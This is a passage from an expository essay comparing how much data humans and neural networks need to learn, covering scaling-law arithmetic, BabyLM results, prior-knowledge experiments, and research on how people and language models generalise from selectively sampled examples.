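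Griffiths and colleagues give a lower figure for people, 10 to 100 million words, because they count the words people need to learn a language. They say language models trained on that amount are much less impressive. In their view, the need for more data is evidence that the models lack human inductive biases. They also think pretraining can give a network new biases, so a pretrained network may learn its next task very differently from an untrained one.

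The ratio of a model's training data to a person's does not measure sample efficiency, because it leaves out what each learned to do. A leading model can discuss tax law in Portuguese and correct programs in dozens of computer languages, which no 18-year-old can do. But Sutskever argues that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but understands it more deeply, and does not make the mistakes that models make. That may be right, but it is a judgement about the quality of understanding, which the ratio does not measure either.

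Driving allows a closer comparison because people and machines are learning the same skill. Patel says a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even counting 16 years of earlier experience, he estimates that this is 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software, which at 30 miles an hour is 333 million hours, or about 3,600 times as much. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads, which at the same speed is only about 70 times as much, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Neither figure measures how many of those miles the companies used in training, so Patel's estimate is plausible but very rough.

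### Evolution and the size of the genome

One objection is that evolution did people's pretraining for them, so a fair count would include billions of years of it. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the result. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, or one byte for each of its 3 billion base pairs. Each pair needs only two bits, because there are four kinds of base, so the true figure is about 0.75 gigabytes. Patel guesses that a leading model has about 5 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up nearly 7,000 times as much space as the genome.

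This is a good argument against the idea that people are born with something like a pretrained network's weights. It does not rule out an inherited inductive bias, which can be very compact. The instruction to apply the same small filters all over an image fits in a sentence, but it means a convolutional network doesn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each part of the picture. Patel accepts something close to this, suggesting that evolution found good settings for the learning process and a good loss function, while the learning itself still happens within a lifetime. If so, evolution explains why people learn so efficiently, even though the genome is small.

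Patel also argues that evolution cannot explain why each additional skill takes a model so much data, since an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language. But this comparison depends on how the model learns, because a pretrained model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the documentation once, with no change to its weights. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative essay on why brains and networks differ, cites similar cases, including a model that learned an unknown language from a book. It concludes that networks are roughly as good as people at learning from small amounts of data in like-for-like comparisons, which makes it puzzling that pretraining takes so much data.

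### Sight, sound and touch

Children also see, hear and touch things, which a count of words leaves out. Patel estimates that including this would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. The total is far larger if the raw signal is counted. From recordings of guinea-pig retinas, Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. A 12-year-old has been awake for about 200 million seconds, so one eye has sent about 2 × 10¹⁵ bits. The other eye adds little because it sees nearly the same scene. If a token of text carries about 4 bits of information, a model trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens has received between 4 × 10¹³ and 4 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, the child has received 5 to 50 times as much data as the model.

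| What the count includes | Person's total | Model's data as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| Words needed to learn a language | 10 to 100 million | 100,000 to 10 million |
| Words by adulthood | 200 million | 50,000 to 500,000 |
| Words and sensory input, as tokens | Tens to hundreds of billions | Under 100 to 10,000 |
| Raw signal from the eyes by age 12 | 2 × 10¹⁵ bits | 0.02 to 0.2 |

The amount of raw sensory data people receive is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from it. Someone who looks at a screen for an hour receives tens of billions of bits, but nearly all of them are predictable from the moment before. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* argues that the useful content of an image usually comes to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, and that small networks learn it easily. It adds that training on images as well as text has not greatly changed how fast language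 models improve with more data.

Patel's main reply is that people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else. By some estimates, vision supplies more than 99% of the sensory signal, so if the quantity of data mattered, blindness from birth would severely impair thought, and it does not. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes a more qualified claim, that deaf and blind people do worse on language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems.

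These cases show that people do not need a particular sense or a huge volume of input. They are weaker evidence that experience of the physical world is unimportant, because a blind child still handles objects, moves around and learns the results of actions through touch and sound. A network trained only on text has no such experience. People also choose what to look at and ask about, so their experience is a selective sample.

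### What a larger network would save

Larger networks generally learn more from each token. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If one synapse corresponds to one weight, the brain is 20 times the size of Patel's 5-trillion-weight model, and a network as large as the brain might need much less data.

Patel tests this with a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, usually called the Chinchilla scaling law after one of their models:

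loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second and third terms are the losses due to limited size and limited data. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments.

The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed budget, increasing N by 1% means reducing D by about 1%. This lowers the size term by α% of its value and raises the data term by β% of its value. The budget is best spent when the two changes cancel out:

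α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is then β/α times the data term, and the two together equal (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. With unlimited weights, the size term disappears. The data term can then grow to fill the whole of that sum without changing the loss. If D′ is the smaller amount of data this requires,

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

and therefore

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

Hoffmann's group found exponents of about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. With these values, even an infinitely large network would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 8.5 (1.82^3.57), and a network 20 times as large would reduce it by a factor of about 4.5. Dividing the 50,000-fold difference by 8.5 still leaves a difference of nearly 6,000-fold, so on these figures network size cannot account for most of it. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

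The calculation assumes that the model started at the compute-optimal point. Developers often train smaller models on more data than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. More of the remaining loss is then due to the model's small size. If a model had trained on ten times the optimal amount of data for its size, unlimited weights would cut the data it needed by a factor of about 29, which is a bigger saving but still a small part of the gap.

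The exponents matter more. Patel says that other constants would not change the nature of the result. The saving would indeed always be finite, but it grows quickly as β falls, because 1/β is itself an exponent. If both exponents were 0.1, the saving would be 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. The available evidence doesn't suggest values that low. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the 2022 results in 2024, they got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which give a saving of about 7.

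A more serious limitation is that the formula describes one way of training one kind of network, and Hoffmann's group fitted it to networks with at most about 16 billion weights. Applying it to a network of unlimited size with very little data means extrapolating far outside that range, and assumes that size and data still contribute separately to the loss, with no new behaviour at extreme sizes. But *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* speculates that a vastly oversized network might settle on more general rules if it were trained briefly on a small and varied set of data, with very large changes to its weights. It suggests testing this by training networks with several trillion weights for relatively few steps. The formula also predicts average loss on text like the training data, so it does not predict how well a larger network would handle something different.

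### Taking away what players know

Another explanation is that most comparisons set a person with prior knowledge against a network with none. On this view, a teenager who learns to drive in 20 or 30 hours is adapting many years of experience with objects, movement and other people to one more task, and a fair comparison would first give the network similar knowledge.

In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much such knowledge matters by removing familiar cues from a simple platform game. Players can normally guess that they control the human-looking figure, that ladders are for climbing and that spikes are dangerous. The researchers made several versions of the game, all with the same underlying structure. One replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, and another added distracting blocks. Others hid which surfaces would bear weight, made things with the same function look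 different, or turned the game on its side so that gravity seemed to pull the wrong way.

Most of these changes slowed people down considerably. When the researchers masked the main cues about objects all at once, the time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising moves. Most of the changes had little effect on a curiosity-driven RL agent, tested on a smaller game of the same kind, because it had never used those cues. It did slow down when similar things no longer looked alike.

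So prior knowledge made people at least ten times faster at this game. The full effect is probably larger, because even in the hardest version players still knew how to steer a figure through space and expected objects to persist. Whether prior knowledge explains most of the gap depends on how large the gap is. Togelius's group gave a figure of 37 hours for a curiosity-driven agent, which is roughly 1,100 times as long as 2 minutes. If that figure applied here, masking the cues would reduce the ratio to about 110. The experiment cannot show whether the remaining factor of 110 comes from knowledge that the players kept or from a better way of learning.

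In 2021, Pedro Tsividis and colleagues built human-like assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals into a program, and it learned Atari-style games almost as efficiently as people. This supports the view that the right assumptions can explain how quickly people learn. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, objects that the program did not use deep learning, so its success is little evidence of what neural networks could do with the same knowledge.

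Byrnes agrees that comparing a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with Waymo's entire training is unfair, because the teenager has already lived for years. But he points out that nobody can take a general learning algorithm, give it the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, add 30 hours in a car and get a driver as good as a person. If anyone could, he argues, the car companies would have done it, because it would be far easier than what they do now.

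One reply is that such a network might not fit in a car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at half a byte each. The brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses. The memory limit could explain why companies have not deployed such a system, but it is not evidence that anyone knows how to train one. A defender of the prior-knowledge explanation gave a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-playing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years of continuous driving is nearly 600 times as long as 30 hours, so even this fairly optimistic estimate leaves a large gap. The defender also agreed that some ideas about learning are still missing.

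EfficientZero V2 shows how far networks can get without human knowledge. It learns to predict what will happen in a game and uses those predictions to plan. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it had an average score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human baseline scores 1. But on nine of the games, people beat every deep reinforcement learning system in the comparison. In Private Eye, which requires long exploration before any reward, EfficientZero V2 scored about 100 points and people scored about 70,000. It did worst in games where Dubey's results suggest that knowing what objects are for would help most.

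Byrnes would not count that as human-like efficiency, because the system gets so much practice inside its own predictions. AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, played about 40 million games against itself. Byrnes says that even if it needed only 100 of them to learn the rules and could have imagined the rest, the 40 million would still be an important fact about how it learns. A person who replays a chess game mentally has to stop attending to something else, so imagined practice uses up part of a lifetime's experience rather than adding to it. Imagined miles do help a company that is short of driving data, because it can collect fewer real ones, but they still count as data when comparing how people and networks learn.

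### Models with a child's supply of words

The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, makes a fairer comparison by limiting how much text a model can learn from. The 2026 round has tracks for corpora of under 10 million and under 100 million words, and *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track covering English, Dutch and Chinese. A model may go through its corpus several times, but the total, counting repeats, can't exceed 100 million words in the smaller English track or 1 billion in the larger one (*Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026).

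The main grammar test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "The keys are lost" and "The keys is lost". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people scored about 89% in a 2020 trial by the test's creators. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that, on 6 May 2026, the best score in any of the new track's three languages was 80.75%, for English. It also reports 85.97% for the paper's own French model on a similar test of Quebec French, though scores in different languages are not directly comparable.

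*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models limited to 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which had trained on trillions of tokens. Most of those tokens were therefore unnecessary for judging grammar. But the small models did worse than both people and Llama on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding, even after fine-tuning, and they did little better than guessing on a test of basic world knowledge. Ten times as much data helped only modestly, raising one model design's average across the language tasks from 57.3 with 10 million words to 63.0 with 100 million.

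The organisers also wanted to replace fine-tuning with instructions and examples in the prompt, but found that 100 million words were too few for robust in-context learning, the ability that lets large models learn new tasks quickly. They cite 2022 work by Catherine Olsson and colleagues, in which the internal mechanism that supports this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is more than ten times the number of words a person takes in by adulthood. A pretrained model may learn a new task from a few examples as fast as a person does, but only after training on far more language.

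The competition does not closely model childhood. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) points out that a model making ten passes through 100 million words gets much more exposure than a child, who hears each sentence once. Ten passes make 1 billion words, five times Patel's figure for adulthood. The organisers of the early rounds set no limit on repetition, arguing that people can go on learning from their memories. Bazin and colleagues find no justification for treating repeated training passes as equivalent to learning from memories.

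The text often isn't much like what children hear, either. Speech addressed to children made up only about 10% of the training data for the winner of the second round, and none of it for the 2025 winner in the 10-million-word track. Replacing other text with such speech has had mixed effects on grammar scores, and arranging the text by hand from simple to complex has not helped consistently. Bazin and colleagues conclude that even with these advantages, models trained on about as many words as a child hears generally do not reach human levels on tests of syntax. They think this points to important differences in how children and language models learn, but they take no position on whether children are born with knowledge of grammar.

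### Learning to recognise a new object

In vision, researchers can directly count how many examples people need. Lee and DiCarlo, in *An empirical assay of view-invariant object learning in humans* (2022), recruited 70 people online to tell apart 64 pairs of invented three-dimensional objects. Each picture appeared for about a fifth of a second and showed an object at a random size, position and angle against a random background. Participants pressed one of two keys and then found out whether they were right.

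People could only guess on the first picture, but they were right 65% of the time on the second. They reached 75% after about four pictures, and 90% of their final accuracy after about six. They averaged 87% on the hundredth picture, but still only about 65% on the hardest tenth of pairs. Before the experiment, Lee and DiCarlo excluded anyone who scored below 85% at telling elephants from bears, so the results describe fairly attentive participants.

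The researchers gave the same task to 1,932 models. Each used one layer of a network already trained on ImageNet to represent the pictures, and a simple learning rule to connect that representation to the two keys. Every model did worse than people over the first five pictures, but many had caught up or gone ahead by the last few. The best model averaged 88% over the whole task, although five of the 22 people who completed all 64 pairs did significantly better. In a second experiment, with a single picture of each object to learn from, the best models had more trouble than people when the researchers blurred the object, changed its size, added noise or deleted some of its pixels.

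The models differed greatly in how closely their learning resembled people's. The layer used to represent the pictures accounted for 99.4% of that variation, and the choice among seven learning rules accounted for 0.1%. This supports the view that fast learning depends mostly on what the learner brings to the task, though all seven rules were simple variants of the same method, so a very different one might have mattered more. The networks had learned their representations from more than a million labelled photographs, and the experiment could not show how much experience people had needed to acquire theirs.

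## How people generalise from limited and biased experience

What a learner should conclude from a few examples depends on how they were chosen as well as how many there are. Suppose a visitor meets three people in an unfamiliar town, all of them nurses. If she met them in the street, the town probably has a lot of nurses, but if she met them in the hospital, she can conclude almost nothing about how common nurses are in the town. In selective sampling, the process that picks the examples leaves out some kinds of case. Most human experience is selective in this way, because people see what is near them, what they look for and what others decide to show them.

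### The size principle

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum studied this kind of inference with a number game. A computer program accepts some of the numbers up to 100. Players see one or more numbers that it accepts and judge which others it would accept. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people were almost certain that the program accepted only powers of two, even though "even numbers" fits those examples equally well.

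If a rule covers |h| numbers and each example is a random pick from them, the probability of a particular series of n examples is

(1/|h|)ⁿ

There are 6 powers of two up to 100, leaving out 1, and 50 even numbers. The four examples are therefore (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800, times as probable under "powers of two" as under "even numbers". (Counting 1 as a power of two reduces this to about 2,600.) This preference for the smaller category, which grows with every example, is called the size principle.

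The ratio depends on how the examples were chosen. Suppose someone picked four numbers at random from 1 to 100 and then asked the program about each. The chance of picking 16, 8, 2 and 64 would be the same whatever the rule, and all four fit both rules, so the ratio would be 1 and the examples would give no reason to prefer either rule. Psychologists call it strong sampling when examples are picked from the concept, and weak sampling when they are picked without regard to it.

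The size principle also explains why people are unsure after one example and confident after four. Suppose there are six possible rules, all equally likely at first.

| Rule | Numbers covered | Probability after 16 | Probability after 16, 8, 2 and 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two | 6 | 33% | 99.98% |
| Squares | 10 | 20% | 0% |
| Numbers ending in 6 | 10 | 20% | 0% |
| Multiples of 8 | 12 | 16% | 0% |
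| Multiples of 4 | 25 | 8% | 0% |
| Even numbers | 50 | 4% | 0.02% |

The learner judges a new number by adding up the probabilities of the rules that cover it. After seeing only 16, it gives 32 a probability of 61% and 36 a probability of 51%. After all four examples, 32 is practically certain and 36 has a probability of 0.02%.

Tenenbaum's players showed the same change. His full model, which also included ranges such as "16 to 23", accounted for 91% of the variation in their average ratings, compared with 74% for a version without the size principle. But he tested only eight players and could adjust two of the model's settings.

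Answers later collected from 606 people support the size principle less clearly. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, found that the standard model matched people's answers slightly better with the size principle removed, scoring 0.33 instead of 0.36, where 0 is a perfect match. Some sets contained only one number, so the size principle had little chance to help. Using the same data, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, found that people increasingly preferred the smallest category as they saw more examples, though less consistently than the model.

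In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026), Lake, Jagadish and Jiang looked for what the model failed to capture in people's answers. Given 66 and 78, the model assigned a probability of 53% to "multiples of 6", a rule that people largely missed. There are 16 multiples of 6 up to 100, so the size principle favours that rule over "even numbers" by about ten to one. The researchers trained a network to imitate the model and then fine-tuned it on people's answers. On new sets of numbers, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with people's answers, compared with 0.66 for the original model. After fine-tuning, the network relied much more on rules about odd and even numbers and final digits. People may well prefer smaller categories, but mainly among the rules they think of.

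### Balls from a box

Infants also seem to consider how someone picked the examples. In *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) showed 15-month-olds a clear-fronted box of blue and yellow balls. An experimenter took out some blue balls, squeezed each one to make it squeak, and then gave the infant a yellow ball. An infant who expected the yellow ball to squeak should squeeze it.

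If the experimenter takes three blue balls from a mostly yellow box, she is probably choosing blue balls on purpose, perhaps because only they squeak. Three blue balls from a mostly blue box could easily be chance. The researchers expressed the evidence that all the balls squeak, rather than only the blue ones, as

L = βⁿ / (α + (1 − α)βⁿ)

Here β is the share of blue balls in the box, n is the number taken out and α is the prior probability that the experimenter is deliberately picking balls that squeak. If all the balls squeak, the chance of getting n blue ones is βⁿ, whether or not she is choosing squeaky balls. If only the blue ones squeak, that chance is 1 when she is choosing squeaky balls and βⁿ when she is picking at random. A low L means the yellow ball probably doesn't squeak. The table uses α = 0.5, except in the last row, where the balls visibly fall out at random and α is 0.

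| Box | Blue balls taken out | L | Infants who squeezed the yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly blue | Three | 0.59 | 80% |
| Mostly yellow | Three | 0.03 | 33%, and 38% in a repeat |
| Mostly yellow | Two | 0.12 | 47% |
| Mostly yellow | One | 0.40 | 82% |
| Mostly yellow | Three, by shaking the box | 1.00 | 76% |

The last row is the most informative, because the infants saw three blue balls come out of the same mostly yellow box. When the balls fell out, most infants tried to squeeze the yellow one. In another version, the experimenter squeezed a single blue ball six times and 82% of infants still squeezed the yellow one, so boredom with squeezing can't explain the low figures either.

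The groups had only about 15 to 17 infants each, so the difference between 80% and 33% comes from 12 infants in one group and 5 in another. The results also leave open whether infants assume from the start that people choose on purpose or work it out from the balls. The model fits the results well under either assumption, but not if infants always assume random picking.

### Examples chosen by a teacher

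A teacher's examples are informative partly because the teacher could have chosen others. *Sampling assumptions* describes a case based on an experiment by Fei Xu and Tenenbaum. In one version, a teacher picks three blue circles from a pile of shapes and calls each one a "wug". In the other, the teacher picks only the first, a child picks two more blue circles, and the teacher confirms that they are wugs. The learner sees three blue wugs in both versions, but a teacher who knew that all circles were wugs would probably have included another colour, while the child may just like blue. In Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments, preschool children kept to the narrowest category only when someone who knew the word had chosen the examples.

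More examples can make people generalise less. If hawks have some unfamiliar property, other birds might have it too. Learning that eagles also have it makes this more likely if someone tested birds at random. But a helpful teacher who picked both hawks and eagles may have meant that only birds of prey have it. Keith Ransom and colleagues found that the second example could make adults generalise more or less, depending on how they thought it had been chosen.

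This kind of inference could help explain how children learn that some sentence forms are wrong even though adults seldom correct them. A form's absence is informative if the speaker was trying to show the learner what is allowed, but much less so if the sentences were a random mixture. In *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, adults learned an artificial language under one of these two assumptions. In a sentence-completion test, those who assumed the examples were random were more likely to accept a form they had never encountered. The evidence is modest because tests in which people produced their own sentences had not shown the same difference.

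Relying on teachers can lead people to wrong conclusions. In 2011, Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues reported that preschoolers explored a toy less and discovered fewer of its other functions when an adult had deliberately taught them one function. The children inferred that the toy had no other functions, which was wrong but reasonable, since a good teacher would have shown them the others.

### Knowing about a filter

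Adults can make similar inferences about filters that don't involve anyone's intentions. In *Selective sampling and inductive inference* (Hayes, Banner and colleagues, 2019), people explored an imaginary planet where every rock they saw was small and contained a substance called plaxium. Half were told that the robot collecting the rocks had a claw that could pick up only small ones. The others were told that it collected rocks in which a special camera had detected plaxium.

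The claw explains why there are no large rocks in the sample, so large rocks may well contain plaxium. The camera would have found large rocks with plaxium if there were any, so their absence suggests that there are none. The 225 participants generally followed this reasoning, and those who knew about the camera thought large rocks less likely to contain plaxium than those who knew about the claw did. There was no clear difference between the groups after two rocks, which could both have been small by chance. The evidence of a difference was strong after six rocks and stronger after 12.

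People did less well when they also had to consider how common large rocks were. If large rocks are rare, the camera might miss them by chance, so not seeing them is weaker evidence. An experiment with 789 people found no clear sign that they adjusted for this, and neither did three variations of it. Hayes and colleagues still conclude from the whole series of experiments that base rates, such as how common large rocks are, play some part.

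### Taking biased samples at face value

In the rock experiments, participants first had to pass a quiz on their instructions, so the filter was fresh in their minds. In ordinary life people get no such reminder, and they often seem to ignore the filter altogether. The psychologist Klaus Fiedler calls this metacognitive myopia, meaning that people can be good at interpreting a sample but poor at questioning whether it is reliable.

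Suppose 900 people play lottery A and 100 play lottery B, and one in ten wins in each. Someone who interviews only the winners will meet 90 from A and 10 from B, so A may look easier to win even though the chances are identical. In *Dyadic judgments based on conflicting samples*, pairs of people worked together to estimate the chances of winning two lotteries. One member of each pair had seen a proper sample of each lottery's results, while the other had seen a biased sample drawn by starting from the wins, as in the interviews. Across three experiments, the pairs failed to tell the proper sample from the biased one, and their joint estimates leaned towards the biased sample's error.

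*Metacognitive myopia in change detection* reports that people often follow a misleading sample even after someone has explained what is wrong with it. Participants judged whether a proportion had risen or fallen between two samples. They readily noticed a rise only when the second sample was also larger, and a fall only when it was smaller, although the size of a sample doesn't indicate whether the proportion has risen or fallen.

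In a 1980 experiment, Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett showed people an interview with a prison guard who was either humane or brutal. The interview changed people's opinion of prison guards in general, even when the researchers had told them that this guard was highly unusual.

People sometimes partly correct for cases missing from a sample. In *Censor Detection*, Hayes, Connor Desai and Kemp (2021) compared several explanations of how people generalise from such samples. The best explanation was that people take a simple average of their prior beliefs and what they observed. It did better than a model that fully corrected for the missing cases, but it failed when people had few observations.

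So people can allow for selection when the filter is simple and obvious, but they don't reliably look for one. The infants could see the whole box, whereas someone reading about successful investors doesn't see the people who followed the same advice and lost money.

### Whether language models allow for selection

Padmanabhan and colleagues tried the number game, and a version that used cities, on five language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. Given Austin, Dallas and Houston, most people would guess that the category is cities in Texas, not American cities. When asked directly, the models showed little sign of the size principle. Llama 3 answered "yes" to 85% of the questions about numbers, compared with 24% for people. GPT-4o could nearly always identify whether a number was even, prime or a power of two, so missing knowledge wasn't the whole problem.

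When the researchers listed each number's properties in the prompt, most of the models began to favour the smallest category as the examples increased, and GPT-4o behaved much like people. GPT-4o also improved when given worked examples of reasoning. However, a simpler explanation than the size principle is that a model could answer "yes" whenever the new number had every listed property that the examples shared. This rule usually gives the smallest category without considering how the examples were chosen.

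Bazigaran and Sohn found a different weakness in o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It hardly generalised from a single example, mostly accepting only the number it had been given. With four examples, it was about as close to the Bayesian model as people were.

These models are old, and neither study told them how the program picked its numbers. A test comparable to the one with the rocks would keep the examples fixed and change only what the model is told about where they came from. *Beyond Skepticism (2026)* describes a similar test. A model translates a text and then receives a different translation, either because a teacher deliberately corrects it or because another player accidentally reveals theirs. The test measures how much more the model revises its answer after the teacher's correction. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs (2024)* includes a test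 of survivorship bias, the mistake of studying only the cases that got through a selection. The model is given figures for how common a characteristic is among successes and among failures. The two figures are nearly equal, so the characteristic does little to distinguish successes from failures, and the test measures how much importance the model gives it anyway.

*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested models as teachers. Each model was shown the route that an imaginary learner had taken through a network of paths with rewards, and could reveal one path to help the learner choose a better route. Most models' choices were closer to those of a teacher who works out which paths the learner doesn't know about than to those given by simpler rules, such as pointing to the largest reward. A model that can choose examples for a learner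 might also be able to interpret examples that a teacher chose for it, but the experiment didn't test this.

Neural networks can follow the size principle. Before fine-tuning, the predictions of the network that Lake and colleagues trained on 100,000 artificial number games matched the Bayesian model's almost perfectly on new sets of numbers (a correlation of 0.997). The examples in those games always came from the concept. Training on numbers picked at random and then labelled would not have taught the network the principle. Text from the web mixes deliberate teaching, accidental remarks and advertising, so a language model would have to learn which assumption about how examples were chosen suits each situation.

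### What a child sees

Cameras worn on infants' heads record the selective sample that a child learns from. In 2017, Elizabeth Clerkin and colleagues analysed mealtime recordings from infants aged about 8 to 10 months. A few objects were in view very often, while most appeared rarely. The common objects tended to be the ones whose names children learn first.

A toddler also sees the same few objects from many angles. Sven Bambach and colleagues (2018) put cameras on toddlers and their parents as they played with 24 toys. Toddlers hold toys close to their faces and turn them around, so a toy often fills the view. A network trained on the toddlers' views recognised the toys better than one trained on the parents' views of the same sessions. The toddlers' views covered each toy well, which fits the finding by Uselis and colleagues that covering more combinations helped much more than adding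 pictures of the same ones.

In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and Transformer networks* (2025), Jacques Pesnot Lerousseau and Christopher Summerfield trained 530 people and a set of transformers on the same rule-learning task. In both groups, repeated examples encouraged memorising, while varied examples encouraged learning a rule that worked on new items. A balanced mixture of common and rare items produced both kinds of learning. People also benefited from seeing the varied examples early in training, but the transformers did not.

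### Networks trained on one child's recordings

Head-camera recordings let researchers train a network on part of a real child's experience. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues, including Lake, used 61 hours of video, about 1% of one child's waking hours between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match video frames with transcripts of what people were saying at the time, much as CLIP learns from captioned pictures.

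The researchers then gave it a word, such as "ball", and four frames from the recordings. It chose the right frame 61.6% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. When they trained it on frames and speech shuffled so that they no longer matched, it did little better than guessing. It could therefore learn the meanings of some words from a child's ordinary experience, without built-in assumptions about how words work.

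The network was much less accurate outside that child's home. It was right 34.7% of the time on plain pictures of single objects from other sources. This is above chance, but a two-year-old who knows the word "ball" can recognise an unfamiliar ball. The network was at a disadvantage because it had only a hundredth of the child's experience and could not touch anything or ask questions, but it had the advantage of receiving written words instead of continuous sound.

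Later work has used more children and looked more closely at what the data contain. Bria Long and colleagues released BabyView in 2024, with 493 hours of recordings from children aged between 6 months and 5 years. Networks trained on it improved with more data but still did worse than networks trained on curated collections, especially in vision. Alvin Tan and colleagues (2025) used a model like CLIP to measure how often speech matches what a child is looking at. They found that matches are fairly rare compared with those in the captioned pictures that networks usually train on, so a child's data are both scarcer and harder to learn words from. Xueyi Ke and colleagues (2025) examined the network from the 2024 experiment and found that some of its internal units responded to kinds of object it had no words for, which means it had learned more about what things look like than the word test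 could detect.

### Choosing what to find out

Children influence what happens to them next, an important part of childhood that a network can't get from a recording. In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to see. Suppose someone knows that a material melts somewhere in a range of 1,024 degrees and wants to find its melting point to within one degree. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time halves it, so ten tests are enough. If they pick temperatures at random instead, n tests leave about 2/n of the original range on average, so they would need about 2,000 tests.

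Children choose some of their experience sensibly. In *Children's exploratory play tracks the discriminability of hypotheses*, children shook a box to find out which of two things was inside. They could easily tell two marbles from eight by the sound, and 87% of them still could when a cloth muffled the eight. They shook the box for longer when the possibilities would sound more alike, as a learner should when the evidence is harder to interpret.

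But *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* questions whether choices like this explain why people need so little data. Its author accepts that active learning could in theory account for the whole difference, but notes that children will watch the same video hundreds of times and often explore a new game almost at random. As a child, he spent weeks running Mario into the first pit to hear the sound effect. A child may get practice or pleasure from this as well as information, but it is far from halving the range with every test.

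Adults also choose poor tests of their guesses. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed "numbers going up by two" and tested it with sets such as 8, 10, 12. The real rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so those sets fit both rules and could not show that the guess was wrong. A set such as 1, 2, 10, which fits only the real rule, would have exposed the mistake. Only 6 of the 29 participants announced the right rule without first announcing a wrong one.

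*Failing to Falsify (2026)* examines the same habit in language models, which have to propose a rule, choose what to test and revise the rule based on the answer. It also reports how well models trained on Wason's task did on mathematics problems when allowed several tries. A model that picks its own tests can also sample selectively, because it may never collect the evidence that would correct it. The best models of 2026 can experiment well in some settings, since GPT-6 Astra had to discover the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games by trying things out.

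### Knowing the answer and not using it

People also often fail to apply knowledge they already have. In 1980, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak tested this with a problem about a doctor whose patient has a stomach tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

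Some participants had first read a story about a general attacking a fortress. Mines on the roads to it would explode under a large force, so he sent small groups along several roads to arrive together. The results below are round figures from these and later experiments.

| What people had been given | Solved the tumour problem |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | About 10% |
| The story first | About 30% |
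| The story first, and a hint to use it | About 75% |

Nearly half the people who had read the story could therefore use it to solve the problem but didn't think of doing so unprompted, even though they had read it only minutes earlier. In further experiments published in 1983, people transferred the idea more often after comparing two different stories with the same solution, which probably helped them notice what the stories had in common.

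People's main difficulty was retrieving the right knowledge, and networks can have a similar problem. The fine-tuned models that Han and McClelland tested had learned the facts but could not use them in reverse, and models did better when the same facts were in the prompt. A hint helps people in a similar way, by bringing the relevant story to mind. The tumour problem itself would be a poor test of today's language models because many textbooks include it along with its solution.

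### Logic and believable conclusions

People's reasoning also transfers poorly between arguments with the same form but different content. Consider the premises "No addictive things are inexpensive" and "Some cigarettes are inexpensive". They imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which most people don't believe. They don't imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although nearly everyone believes this. In 1983, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people to judge whether conclusions like these followed from their premises. The table shows how often people accepted the conclusions.

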